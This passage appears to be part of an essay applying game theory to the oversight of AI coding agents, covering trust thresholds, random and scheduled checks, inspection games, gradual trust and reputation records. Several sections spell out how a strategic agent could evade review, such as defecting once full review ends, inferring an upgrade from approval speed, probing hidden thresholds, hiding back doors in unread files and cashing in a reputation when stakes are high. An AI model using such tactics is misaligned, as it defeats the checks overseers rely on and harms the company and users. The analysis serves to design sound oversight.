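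The limit does not depend on the length of the game. In a game of 1,000 rounds with a δ of 10%, a self-interested agent behaves just like a tit-for-tat player for at least the first 928 rounds. It really does cooperate for as long as its reputation remains valuable.

Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which the overseer knows that the agent is self-interested, but the agent isn't sure that the overseer knows. The agent keeps up its reputation in the hope of deceiving the overseer, and the overseer plays along because both earn more that way. A company could therefore sensibly rely on an agent it knows to be strategic, provided the end of the interaction is still far off.

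Cooperation still unravels, though, if the only uncertainty is whether one of the players enjoys mutual cooperation. The other player will certainly defect in the last round, and even someone who enjoys mutual cooperation has no reason to cooperate with a defector. Uncertainty about both players can support cooperation, but does not guarantee it.

Experiments with people broadly fit the theory. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) cites evidence that people cooperate more at the start of longer games and less as a game goes on. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 theory and found that it predicted behaviour well. But participants who had no chance to build a reputation kept cooperating at a steady rate, even after 200 one-off games, which suggests that some people are simply altruistic. According to *Large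 language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 10% to 20% of people typically still cooperate in the final round, and some language models also defect late.

An overseer therefore has to worry about the end of an agent's service as well as the period just after an upgrade. If a company announces when it will replace its coding agent, the agent has less and less to lose by defecting as the date approaches. Keeping the date uncertain can help. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible.

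### What the models assume, and where AI may differ

Each of these models gives players fixed payoffs. Nobody can simply look up T or R for an AI agent, and the agent may not have goals in any ordinary sense. The models are still relevant, because selection can produce strategic behaviour without planning. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on digital organisms. The researchers wanted to keep replication rates low and measured them in test episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly everywhere except in the tests.

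Perret and colleagues compare trust-based defection to *scheming*, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals during training but pursues different goals once monitoring relaxes. They suggest that researchers could set the model's payoffs using experiments on AI systems. Until someone does, figures such as the 0.98% break-even rate illustrate the reasoning but are not estimates of how often a company should check.

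The trust-based defector also has to know when it has reached the threshold. An AI model that keeps no memory between tasks may be unable to count its own successes. Kovařík and colleagues consider an AI coding assistant that must get through 1,000 tests without defecting before it is given 10,000 real tasks. If it can't tell the tests from the real tasks, it can't wait for the tests to end before it defects. When it gains nothing from honest work, its best plan is to defect at random in about one of every 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it would write insecure code in about ten of the real tasks.

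The result changes if some real tasks contain an unmistakable sign that they are real. The assistant can then behave well everywhere else and defect only when it sees the sign. If such signs are common enough to make this its best plan, adding more tests will not help catch it. In a threshold scheme, an upgrade that gives the agent new permissions could be such a sign.

The models rest on two optimistic assumptions about detection, that a check never misses a defection and that the agent can't predict which rounds the overseer will check. A predictable schedule would weaken deterrence. In the worked example, if checks miss half of the defections they examine, a 5% check rate is equivalent to a 2.5% rate with perfect checks, and the defector's average payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.64. Kovařík and colleagues raise a more serious possibility, that an agent can do some harm that the evaluator can't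 distinguish from good work. Such an agent never has to risk an open defection, and checking more often does not deter it.

The threshold-trust model is too pessimistic about software in one respect. In the model, a check finds a defection only after the partner has suffered from it, so even constant checking can't prevent a defection in the final round. But an engineer who reviews a software change before accepting it can reject it, in which case the agent gains nothing from defecting.

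Punishment may be the weakest part of the comparison with AI. In the worked example, a defector who is discovered loses a lot because both players then defect for the rest of the game. But a trusting player who returns to tit-for-tat will cooperate again soon after the partner does. At a 5% check rate, with S at −1, an agent that defects until discovery and then resumes cooperating averages about 1.07 a round, compared with 1.00 for steady cooperation. The simulations did not include this strategy.

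A company that responds to a defection only by returning to full review has the same difficulty. The coding agent can go back to earning 1 a round from honest work, so it loses only the chance to defect again. An agent that does not value future work has even less to lose, and only full review before acceptance would make it better off behaving well. The same may be true of one copy of a model if discovery affects only later copies and that copy does not value what happens to them.

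## Game theory: random checks and random thresholds

An overseer who cannot review everything can still make defection risky by leaving the agent unsure whether its work will be checked. The overseer might hide the trust threshold, so that the agent does not know when full review ends, or keep checking a random share of the work after the agent reaches the threshold. These defences are easy to confuse because both rely on chance, but checks still stop at the threshold if the overseer only hides it.

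### A worked comparison

Suppose the coding agent gains 4 from a defection that nobody checks and loses 16 from one that a check catches. The 16 is the agent's total loss on discovery, including future work, which the threshold-trust formula counted round by round. If the chance of a check is q, a defection earns 4(1 − q) − 16q on average, which is positive only when q is below 4/20, or 20%.

With a known threshold of 50, the engineer reads the first 50 changes and none after that. An agent is certain to lose 16 if it defects during the first 50 changes, but certain to gain 4 if it waits until change 51.

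With a hidden threshold, the company picks a whole number from 1 to 100, all equally likely, and the engineer reads that many changes before stopping. The engineer has a 50% chance of reading change 51, because the number must be 51 or higher, so defecting on that change would lose the agent 6 on average. The chance falls by one percentage point with each change. An agent that defects would break even on average at change 81 and gain from change 82 onward.

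With a permanent check rate of at least 20%, the agent gains nothing on average by defecting, however long it waits. At exactly 20% it breaks even, so a prudent overseer would set the rate a little higher. At 25%, the agent loses an average of 1 per defection.

| Rule | Average gain from defecting on change 51 | First change on which defection pays | Changes read per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold of 50, then no checks | 4 | 51 | 50 |
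| Hidden threshold from 1 to 100, then no checks | −6 | 82 | about 50 |
| Known threshold of 50, then 5% | 3 | 51 | about 98 |
| Hidden threshold from 1 to 100, then 5% | −6.5 | 86 | about 98 |
| Known threshold of 50, then 20% | 0 | never | 240 |

Hiding the threshold adds almost no work for the engineer, but it only delays defection. A patient agent can wait until change 101 and then gain 4 without risk. The company could pick the threshold from a wider range, but if full review ever ends and nothing replaces it, the chance of a check eventually drops below 20%.

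A hidden threshold is weaker still against an agent that can defect repeatedly. If nobody reacts to its first defection, the agent learns that full review has ended and can defect on every later change. Suppose the job lasts 100 changes and discovery prevents any further defection. Probing is then profitable from change 6. The best time to start is change 53, which gives an expected gain of about 92. A known threshold of 50 would give the agent 200, so hiding the threshold roughly halves the gain. Under a permanent 20% review rate, the agent learns nothing useful from a successful defection, because the next change carries the same risk.

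### When the agent can see the upgrade

Hiding the threshold does not help if the agent can see that its treatment has changed after passing it. Review comments may stop, or changes may go into the product within seconds instead of 15 minutes. An agent that waits for such a sign before defecting faces no risk of a check, whatever threshold the company picked.

Even an imperfect sign of the upgrade can be enough for an agent to exploit. Suppose 10% of changes are accepted within a minute under full review, and 95% after the upgrade. If an agent thinks the two regimes are equally likely and then sees one change accepted that quickly, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that it is still under full review from 50% to about 10%. Defecting on the next change is then worthwhile.

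The company could hide which changes it reads by holding every change for a similar time and attaching plausible comments to the unread ones. This would sacrifice some of the speed the company hoped to gain from the upgrade, and it could not hide new permissions. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* explores a related case, in which an overseer hides from an AI system whether a task is real or a test. The uncertainty could lead some misaligned systems to reveal themselves and others to behave as the overseer wants. But both effects require real tasks and tests to look the same, as Kovařík and colleagues' coding assistant example showed.

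Permanent random checks need less secrecy. The engineer can tell the agent the check rate, and may want to, since an agent that underestimates the rate will not be deterred by it. The engineer only has to keep the agent from predicting which changes will be read, and the simplest way is to pick changes at random after the agent has submitted them.

### How few checks are enough

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that commits to inspecting a random 10% of the code modules that have passed a first evaluation. In the worked example, a 10% rate would deter the agent only if its loss from being discovered were at least 36 instead of 16. A 1% rate would require a loss of 396. In theory, an overseer can keep cutting the check rate indefinitely by raising the loss. The paper shows that, for a similar reason, no best contract exists under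 some conditions. Contracts get closer to the ideal by offering ever larger payments with ever smaller probability, but no real budget could cover those payments, and the risk would put off any risk-averse agent.

If the stakes are fixed and the overseer cannot run enough checks, spreading them evenly can be a mistake. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) imagine 100 citizens, half of whom would commit a crime unless they were certain to be caught. The police can check only 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, and all 50 crime-prone people commit crimes. If they announce that they will check all 50 people with brown eyes, only the 25 crime-prone people with blue eyes commit crimes.

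The same reasoning applies to an engineer who can read only 10% of changes when deterrence requires reading 20%. The checks deter nothing if the engineer spreads them evenly across all files, but if the engineer announces a 20% rate for half of the files and ignores the rest, the checks protect that half.

However, Eeckhout and colleagues assume that offenders cannot easily move from one group to the other, just as people cannot change their eye colour. A coding agent that can choose where to put a back door will put it in the files nobody reads. Concentrated checks are therefore most useful against harm that can occur only in particular places, such as the code that handles payments.

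The required checking rate also depends on whether a caught agent keeps its gain. In Eeckhout and colleagues' model it does, so an offence is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the penalty times the chance of a check. With a gain of 4 and a penalty of 16, the break-even rate is 25%, compared with 20% if a caught agent loses its gain. An agent may also keep its gain when an engineer reads its changes only after they have gone live.

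### Scheduled or random inspections

Reading a change reveals only whether that change is good, but many inspections reveal something longer-lasting, such as a kitchen's hygiene or the security of a whole software system. The overseer then has to decide when to inspect. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, studied this choice for a firm whose quality is either high or low. The firm's quality is reset at random times, and is more likely to become high if the firm is making an effort at that moment. The firm's income depends on its reputation, which is the public's estimate of the chance that its quality is high. Each inspection has a fixed cost and reveals the true quality to everyone. The overseer cannot impose fines but can commit to an inspection policy in advance.

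The firm makes a full effort only if it always expects an inspection soon enough. Let τ be the time until the next inspection, r the interest rate, λ the average number of resets a year and k the cost of effort. The expected value of e^(−(r+λ)τ) must never fall below q = k(r + λ)/λ. The exponential shrinks as the inspection gets further away, both because the firm cares less about distant income and because another reset may wipe out the effect of today's effort.

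With r at 10%, one reset a year and k at 0.2 (a fifth of the income from a perfect reputation), q is 0.22. Scheduled inspections can then be at most ln(1/q)/(r + λ), or about 1.4 years, apart. If inspections occur at random with a constant probability per unit of time, a rate of (r + λ)q/(1 − q) is enough, which is 0.31 a year, or one every 3.2 years on average. Random timing needs less than half as many inspections because it motivates the firm equally at every moment. Scheduled inspections have to be frequent enough to motivate the firm just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away, so they are more frequent than necessary the rest of the time.

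Random checks are therefore best when the overseer mainly wants to motivate firms, while periodic reviews are better when it mainly wants information. With random timing, the overseer will sometimes inspect a firm again the day after it passed, when there is little to learn. The overseer learns more by waiting until the firm's quality has become uncertain.

If both aims matter, the best policy may combine fixed-time and random inspections. Each firm gets an inspection "holiday" of fixed length. When it ends, the overseer inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times, at a constant rate. With the numbers above and a six-month holiday, the overseer would inspect about 21% of firms when the holiday ended.

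When information has some value, low inspection costs favour a fixed schedule, because the overseer would inspect often enough to keep the firm honest anyway. Costly inspections and costly effort favour random timing. Quality that changes quickly also favours random timing, because a firm that knows the date can improve just beforehand. Varas and colleagues note that inspectors in the UK have visited outstanding schools every five years and inadequate ones every two. This is a form of threshold-based trust, and it makes sense in their model if information about weak schools is worth more.

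For an AI agent, this suggests checking individual pieces of work at random and scheduling reviews of broader questions, such as whether a monitor still catches planted faults. If the agent is careless, the overseer needs only information, so announcing the dates does no harm.

The best timing for inspections also depends on the kind of work. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) cites a result that, when overseers can commit to a policy, random inspections motivate an agent best if its effort prevents breakdowns, while periodic inspections work best if its effort produces breakthroughs.

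This is because breakdowns and breakthroughs both end the job. A guard who neglects a power plant may cause an accident and lose the job before a distant inspection, which makes that inspection a weak threat. The guard therefore needs to face some chance of an inspection soon, at every moment. A researcher who slacks off delays the discovery that would end the project, and so is more likely to still be there for a scheduled inspection.

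Keeping a server secure is like guarding the plant, and searching for a proof is like the research project. An unnoticed back door fits neither case well, because the agent keeps its job. If conduct does not affect how long the job lasts, and an inspection always reveals past neglect, scheduled and random inspections work equally well in this model.

### Why overseers stop checking

Random checks deter an agent only if it believes the overseer will carry them out. That is hard to guarantee, because the overseer finds nothing when the checks work. If a 20% rate deters the coding agent completely, the engineer will spend 50 hours reviewing 200 of every 1,000 changes and find no defections. Skipping the next review would save 15 minutes, and the agent would not notice. But if the agent expects the engineer to reason this way, the checks will not deter it.

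Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. Suppose a defection in an unread change loses the company 50 hours of work, and a review prevents the whole loss. If the engineer can't commit to a review rate in advance, they will review a change only if the chance of a defection is at least one in 200, since a 15-minute review takes a two-hundredth of 50 hours. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the agent defects on 0.5% of changes and the engineer reads 20%. The engineer would stop reading if the agent defected less often, and reading more than 20% of changes would make the agent stop defecting.

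In this equilibrium, the company spends an average of 3 minutes per change on review and loses another 12 to defections that nobody reads. The total is 15 minutes, the same as reviewing everything. If the engineer could commit to a review rate just above 20%, the defections would stop and the total would fall to about 3 minutes. *Inspection games*, a 2002 handbook chapter by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, uses the term "leadership" for this advantage, which the inspector gains by announcing a strategy and being bound by it.

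Harsher penalties are a poor substitute for commitment. If the agent's loss on discovery rose from 16 to 36, the engineer's equilibrium check rate would fall from 20% to 10%, and the agent would still defect on 0.5% of changes because the defection rate depends only on the engineer's payoffs. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI system that solves problems and another that audits it. The paper also cites laboratory experiments in which human inspectors checked less when punishments were higher, but offenders responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts. Penalties may therefore do more good in practice than the equilibrium suggests.

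### Trust and neglect over time

Achim and Knoepfle (2025), in *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, studied an overseer who can't commit to future checks and deals with the same agent indefinitely. The agent's quality again changes at random moments and depends on its effort. At each moment, the overseer decides whether to approve the agent's work and whether to pay for an inspection, which is the only way to learn the agent's quality. The agent benefits from approval and dislikes effort, and there are no fines.

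The overseer approves the work when it is confident enough that the quality is high. For instance, if approving good work gains it 1 and approving bad work loses it 4, it needs to be more than 80% confident. Achim and Knoepfle use "trust" to mean this confidence, not reduced checking. In any equilibrium with inspections, the overseer's confidence determines which of three regions it is in.

When the overseer's confidence is high, it approves everything without inspecting, and the agent makes no effort. This is called *blind trust*. The overseer understands that the agent is making no effort, so its confidence gradually declines. If quality is reset once a year on average, confidence falls from 100% just after a successful inspection to 90% in about five and a half weeks.

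A proof by contradiction shows that effort must be zero in this region. Suppose the agent made an effort when the overseer's confidence was high. Its incentive would grow as the next inspection approached, so it would eventually make a full effort. The overseer's confidence would then rise instead of falling, so the inspection would never come. Without an inspection to prepare for, the agent would have no reason to make an effort.

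As confidence falls, it enters the *inspection* region. In the equilibria where the agent makes any effort, the overseer now inspects at random at a constant rate, while still approving the work. The agent starts to make some effort, and makes more as confidence falls further. It never makes full effort in this region, because the overseer would then have no reason to inspect.

If an inspection finds low quality, the overseer's confidence drops to zero and the relationship enters *blind distrust*, in which the overseer neither approves the agent's work nor checks it. The outcome then depends on what each expects of the other. If the agent expects no further inspections, it stops trying and the relationship ends. If it expects another chance, it makes a full effort, and after a fixed period the overseer does a scheduled inspection that can restore its confidence.

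Achim and Knoepfle see similar patterns in practice. The US workplace safety agency leaves at least two years between inspections of the same site. In foreign aid to Pakistan and Kenya, corruption rose until donors froze their funds. The freeze led to reforms and then to new aid.

The decline in effort under blind trust resembles the behaviour of a trust-based defector, but the agent is only responding to the absence of checks. The overseer knows about the decline and accepts it because another inspection so soon is not worthwhile. An overseer who could commit to a policy in advance would do better. According to Achim and Knoepfle, the best long-run policy would be either to inspect at a fixed rate and always approve, with the agent always making an effort, or to end the relationship.

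### When cheaper oversight makes things worse

In this model, cheaper inspections can remove the agent's motivation. The agent values the relationship partly for the time it spends unchecked. When inspections become cheaper, an overseer who cannot commit inspects more often, which shortens the unchecked periods and leaves the agent with less to lose from failing an inspection. If approval was only just valuable enough to motivate the agent before, it may stop making any effort.

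The result applies only near that margin. Very expensive inspections are no better, since the overseer then never inspects and the agent never tries. The result also doesn't apply to an overseer who can commit to an inspection policy, because that overseer could keep the old policy at a lower cost. It assumes that the agent prefers not to be inspected, which is plausible for a supplier but unknown for any given AI agent.

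Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) find in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* that a regulator's partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. This matters most when people must review the violations the AI flags and there are too few reviewers to keep up.

For example, suppose an engineer can investigate 20 reports a week. A monitor reads 1,000 changes, five of which are violations, and reports three of the violations and ten harmless changes. The engineer investigates all 13 reports and finds the three violations. The company then switches to a more sensitive monitor, which reports all five violations and 95 harmless changes. If the engineer picks 20 of these 100 reports at random, they will find one violation on average. The chance that a defection has consequences has fallen from 60% to 20%, the break-even rate in the worked example, even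 though the monitor now detects every violation. Jin and colleagues conclude that a low false-alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

### The case for a schedule

Unlike a scheduled check, a random check can be skipped without anyone noticing. Achim and Knoepfle's *Relational enforcement* shows that an overseer who cannot commit to carrying out checks may therefore do best with a predictable schedule. In the paper's model, a firm must comply with a regulation but sometimes fails despite its best efforts. The firm always knows whether it is complying and reports this to the overseer, who can inspect it and impose fines up to a limit.

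In the best arrangement that produces full effort and honest reports, the overseer inspects at fixed intervals for as long as the firm reports that it is complying. A firm that reports a lapse pays an immediate fine, then pays a steady charge and faces no inspections until it complies again. The initial fine increases as the next inspection approaches, because otherwise the firm might keep quiet and hope to fix the problem before the inspection.

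Since the reports are honest, the overseer learns nothing new from these inspections. The overseer carries them out because the firm would notice a missed date, conclude that nobody was watching and stop making an effort. If the dates were random, the firm could not tell a skipped inspection from an ordinary gap, and the overseer would be tempted to skip inspections.

A timetable can require many more inspections than a random policy that the overseer is bound to follow. Suppose a year's full effort costs the firm 1, the harshest punishment costs it 20 and the interest rate is 10%. The firm's compliance can change once a year on average, and each time it can, full effort secures compliance with 90% probability. Under Achim and Knoepfle's formulas, a timetable requires an inspection after every 20 months of compliance, while an overseer who could commit to random inspections would need one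 only about every six years. The reason to use a schedule is therefore the overseer's inability to commit, not self-reporting by itself.

Scheduled inspections also work badly when conduct leaves no lasting trace. Achim and Knoepfle show that as compliance becomes more short-lived, scheduled inspections have to become almost continuous, and their cost rises without limit. For example, if an engineer reads only the changes submitted on the first of each month, the coding agent has no reason to behave on any other day.

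Honest self-reports also depend on a credible threat of inspection. Achim and Knoepfle give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which increasingly let aircraft makers certify their own planes. By 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its own work, and two crashes of its 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congressional investigators blamed the crashes largely on inadequate oversight.

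Without fines, self-reports are useful in fewer situations. In Achim and Knoepfle's 2025 model, an agent that has failed an inspection can usefully report that it has improved, because it wants the overseer to inspect it again. An agent in good standing wants to avoid inspections and would send whatever message made one less likely, so the overseer learns nothing from its messages. An AI agent's assurance that its work needs no review has the same problem.

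### How to make checks credible

An organisation can have one party decide when to inspect and another carry out the inspections. The party that decides then has less reason to cancel an inspection, because it does not have to do the work. In German banking supervision, as Achim and Knoepfle describe it, the European Central Bank or the regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out. Paying someone else to do both tasks would not help, because that person would be just as tempted to skip checks.

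Rewarding a supervisor separately for monitoring can also restore commitment, according to research cited in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, but it gives the supervisor and the agent an opportunity to collude. The paper's own AI auditing scheme includes hidden random reviews of work that the auditor did not flag, so the overseer can find missed errors whatever the auditor reports.

An overseer with many agents can let them verify how many random checks it makes in total. Varas and colleagues suggest committing to inspect a certain fraction of firms in every period. No firm knows whether it will be chosen, but if the overseer publishes the results, all of them can see whether it carried out the promised number of inspections. The US Environmental Protection Agency's public database, for instance, listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year to April 2021.

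A software company can do something similar with a single agent, because it keeps a record of every change. It could review a random fifth of the week's changes every Friday and publish the number reviewed. The agent would know when the review takes place but not which changes it will cover, and a missed Friday would be obvious to everyone. But a bad change could be in use for up to a week before anyone read it. To avoid this, a program could select changes at random as they arrive and block those until a reviewer approves them. An engineer short of time could then delay a check but not quietly skip it, unless someone switched the program off.

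## Game theory: limiting what trust unlocks and how it is lost

In the 100-round example of the threshold-trust formula, a check rate of 1% was enough to deter an agent that gained 1.5 from each defection. Deterring an agent that could gain much more would take far more checking. An overseer who can't check that often can instead limit what a trusted agent can do, so that it gains less by defecting, or make trust harder to recover, so that it loses more.

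### When one defection is worth a great deal

Take the same game, with a threshold of 10 and free checks, but let one defection be worth 50. A steady cooperator still earns 100 over the whole game. At a check rate of 5%, an agent that defects after the threshold can expect about 20 profitable defections and a total of about 1,000. Defection remains more profitable than cooperation until the check rate exceeds about 56%, because only then do the expected gains fall below the 90 that the agent would have earned by cooperating after the threshold. (This goes well beyond the range that Perret and colleagues studied, where the payoff from a defection is at most 2.)

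If a defection is worth more than 90, an agent benefits from defecting even when its partner checks every round, because it keeps its first gain and can lose only the rest of the game. An agent that chooses when to defect can benefit from a smaller gain. With a gain of 50, it is better off defecting at any point in the last 49 rounds, even if discovery is certain.

The overseer therefore has to consider the largest gain within the agent's reach, not just the typical one. Most of a coding agent's changes may offer it little to gain, but the agent may also have access to the company's payment system. If the company removes that access, a low check rate may be enough again.

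### Blocking an act or punishing it

Requiring approval before an act prevents the gain from any bad request the reviewer catches, whereas checking afterward can only deter the act through the prospect of a later loss. If the reviewer catches 90% of bad requests, the expected gain from an attempt worth 50 falls to 5, before counting any punishment.

This difference matters most for harm that nobody can undo. An engineer can still fix a bug in a web page after finding it a week later. But if the coding agent has published customers' private records, the company can only learn what happened from a check a week later. The threat of punishment might have prevented the act, but only if the agent understood the threat and valued what it would lose. Requiring approval also stops an agent that makes an honest mistake or doesn't care about its future.

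Every irreversible act needs approval, because a reviewer who sees a random half of them will miss about half of the bad ones. Reviewing them all adds little time if such acts are rare. If ten of every 1,000 changes could do irreversible harm, reading all ten and 5% of the rest takes about 15 hours, compared with 12.5 hours for 5% of everything and 250 hours for full review. The upgrade then reduces checking only for changes whose harm the company could repair.

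Approval still works only if the reviewer notices what is wrong and the company knows in advance which acts are irreversible. It also delays the work.

### Cashing in a reputation

A good record on small matters can be poor evidence about large ones. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a person deciding whether to trust someone who may be a friend or an enemy and can show reliability only through conduct. An enemy gives accurate information for a while so that it will be believed later. The importance of the information varies from round to round, and when the stakes are high enough, the enemy uses its reputation to deceive.

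In a simplified example, an agent earns 1 from each honest round, the job has a 1% chance of ending after each round, and any defection ends it at once. In most rounds the agent could gain 20 by defecting, but in one round in 1,000 it could gain 500. Staying honest in ordinary rounds is worth about 136 to the agent, including the chance of gaining 500 later, so it refuses every opportunity worth 20 and takes the first one worth 500. A record of 100 rounds has about a 90% chance of containing no opportunity worth 500, so it will usually be clean and won't show what the agent does when 500 is at stake.

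Chance determines the stakes in this example, but an overseer can often choose them. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) reports that Sobel's paper also models a lender who chooses the size of each loan to a borrower who may be a friend or an enemy. In equilibrium, the loans grow gradually.

### Starting small

Joel Watson showed in papers from 1999 and 2002 that, however rare good partners are, lasting cooperation with them is always possible if the relationship starts small enough. Hua and Watson extended this to agents with many levels of temptation.

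In the model, the overseer sets the stakes α in each period, from 0 to 1. If the agent cooperates, both earn α. If it betrays, the relationship ends, the agent receives αx and the overseer loses αc. Only the agent knows x, its temptation to betray. In the numerical example, a payoff in the next period is worth about 90% as much as one now, so permanent cooperation at full stakes is worth about 10.5. An agent with x below 10.5 can cooperate forever, but one with a higher x will betray eventually. The overseer wants the betrayal to happen while α is small.

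This works only if the stakes rise slowly. An agent prefers to delay betrayal if the stakes grow by more than a factor of (x − 1)/(0.905x) per period. That limit is 6.8% growth per period for an agent with x = 30, but only 0.9% for one with x = 11.5. If the stakes grow by 3% per period, agents with x above about 14.7 betray at once, while those with x between 10.5 and 14.7 wait until the stakes stop rising. Raising the stakes from a tenth of their full level slowly enough to expose the agent with x = 11.5 would take more than 250 periods.

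Gradual stakes therefore expose the most tempted agents first, and a patient agent can stay hidden for longer. Suppose that a payoff in the next period is worth 99% as much as one now. More agents will then cooperate forever, because betrayal is worthwhile only if x exceeds 100. But an agent with x = 150 will delay betrayal unless the stakes grow by less than 0.34% per period, and at that rate they take about 685 periods to rise from a tenth of their full level to the full level.

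The overseer may also find it hard to stick to a slow schedule. In one of Hua and Watson's equilibria, every bad agent betrays in the first period, so a single good period proves that an agent is safe. The overseer would then want to jump straight to full stakes. But a bad agent that foresaw the jump would cooperate once and then betray. Hua and Watson therefore look for schedules that the overseer would never want to change partway through. Under these schedules, the stakes rise steadily and the bad agents betray in turn, from the most tempted to the least.

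When periods are very short, the model gives a single schedule. It follows from their equations that the stakes should start at q^(rc+1), where q is the share of good agents, r is the discount rate and c is the overseer's loss from a betrayal at full stakes, measured in periods of full cooperation. With 95% good agents and a discount rate of 10%, the starting levels are:

| Overseer's loss from betrayal (c) | Starting stakes, as a share of full stakes |
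|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% |

The time to reach full stakes is proportional to rc + 1, so it is about 90 times as long for a loss of 1,000 as for a loss of 1. For very large harms, gradual trust comes close to never granting full access, so prior approval may be more practical.

Starting small has some experimental support. Hua and Watson cite a laboratory study in which people who were very uncertain about their partners built trust when they could start with low stakes and then raise them.

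However, the model assumes that the overseer notices every betrayal immediately, so a company that raises the stakes and reduces monitoring at the same time loses much of the benefit. It also assumes that the gain from betrayal is proportional to the stakes. An agent that wants something only full access can provide has no reason to betray earlier, so no schedule, however slow, will expose it.

### How long records should last

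An agent's incentives also depend on how long the overseer remembers its conduct. In a 2014 paper, Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz studied a market in which new customers see only how a seller behaved in the last few periods. In the simplest cycle with a five-period record, an opportunistic seller cheats once, behaves well for five periods until the record is clean, and cheats again. It therefore cheats one customer in six, or one in 51 if the record covers 50 periods.

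Customers who can still see the old offence know that the seller is opportunistic, but they trust it more and more because it has a reason to behave while it is cleaning up its record. The loss falls on a later customer who sees only good conduct. Liu and Skrzypacz call this rise and collapse of trust a "reputation bubble". Mell (2015) notes in *Fooling Some of the People Some of the Time* that the bubbles last longer when the record is longer.

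In Mell's own model, a longer record can weaken a seller's incentive to behave well. Each customer hears about one past action, drawn at random from the m actions that people remember. Suppose a seller earns 5 by cheating a trusting customer and 3 by serving them well, but 1 by cheating a wary customer and nothing by serving them well. Suppose also that the seller values next period's income at 90% of today's. A seller with a thoroughly bad reputation will then start to rebuild it only if m is below 27. Above that, one good action changes too little of what customers might hear. An overseer who averages an agent's score over thousands of actions has a similar problem, because no single action moves the average much.

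An alternative is to count only violations. *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations* (Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser, 2010) studies agents whose temptation to betray varies from round to round. Each recorded betrayal is a "black mark", and an agent that reaches a set number of marks is never trusted again. In one example, an honest round earns the agent 1, betrayal earns it an extra amount drawn at random between 0 and 30, and the agent has a 2% chance of leaving after each round. Solving the paper's equations for a limit of three marks shows that an agent betrays in 25% of rounds when it has no marks, 18% when it has one, and none when it has two. The agent becomes more careful with each mark because it is closer to the limit.

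Ten marks is the highest limit at which trusting a new agent is still worthwhile, and at that limit the agent betrays in 48% of rounds. Aperjis and colleagues also show that this maximum stays the same if people can see how many interactions an agent has completed. A long good record therefore doesn't justify allowing more violations, because the agent would use the extra allowance.

Overseers may want to keep good and bad records for different lengths of time. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) models sellers whose quality changes over time. Suppose that good work is worth 2 to a buyer and bad work nothing, sellers need a price of at least 1, and 40% of sellers are good. Work from a random seller is worth 0.8 on average, so an uninformed buyer will not pay 1. After a bad report, the chance that the seller is good rises towards 40% but never exceeds it, so nobody buys from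 that seller again. Every seller eventually gets a bad report, so trade eventually stops if records last forever.

Good reports also become outdated. If each seller's quality is reset once a year on average, a seller with a good report is more likely to be bad than good once the report is about 1.8 years old. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that trade can survive in such a market if negative records last long enough and positive ones expire quickly. Good sellers then soon rejoin the group with no record, while bad sellers stay out of it for a long time. The group becomes good enough for buyers to take a chance on its members and learn their current quality.

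Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo mention earlier work by Ronel Elul and Piero Gottardi that recommends the opposite for borrowers, forgetting defaults and remembering repayments forever. In their own model, that policy would end trade when average quality is low. For AI agents, the case for letting good records expire is strong, especially if the company may replace the underlying model. The case for ever deleting bad records is weaker than in a market. A company can test whether a distrusted agent has improved by giving it work under full review, whereas a seller without customers has no way to show improvement.

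### Downgrades between two groups

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed a model of how regulators could get more compliance from few inspections. The regulator puts firms into two groups. Firms in the light group face few inspections and small or no fines, but a firm moves to the close group if an inspection finds a violation. Firms in the close group face more frequent inspections and higher fines, and can return to the light group after an inspection finds them in compliance.

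Suppose complying costs a firm 1 per round. The regulator inspects 5% of the time in the light group and 20% in the close group. A firm caught violating in the light group is only moved to the close group, while one caught in the close group is fined 4. A firm in the close group that passes an inspection returns to the light group. The firm values costs in the next round at 99% of costs now.

The expected fine in the close group is 0.8 per round, less than the cost of complying, so the fine alone would not deter violations. But the firm also wants to return to the light group, where it can violate the rules for 20 rounds on average before an inspection detects a violation. If the firm starts in the close group, complying there and violating in the light group costs it about 23 in total, compared with 80 for violating all the time, so it complies in the close group.

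It spends 20% of its time there, so the regulator gets 20% compliance with an average inspection rate of 8%. If the regulator inspected every firm at 8% and kept the fine at 4, the expected fine would be only 0.32 and nobody would comply. Economists call this extra effect "enforcement leverage".

In the example, the light group is attractive because the firm can violate the rules there, which it does 80% of the time. A firm that complied in both groups would pay 1 per round in either, so a transfer would leave it no worse off. In AI oversight, a downgrade can therefore produce good behaviour throughout only if the close group is worse for an agent that behaves well, for instance because the agent loses permissions or work that it values.

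In the example, if violations in the light group carried no fine, the close group would have to lower a compliant agent's payoff by an extra 4.2 per round to deter them. The reduction has to be this large because a downgrade lasts only five rounds on average. If it lasted 50 rounds, an extra 0.6 per round would be enough.

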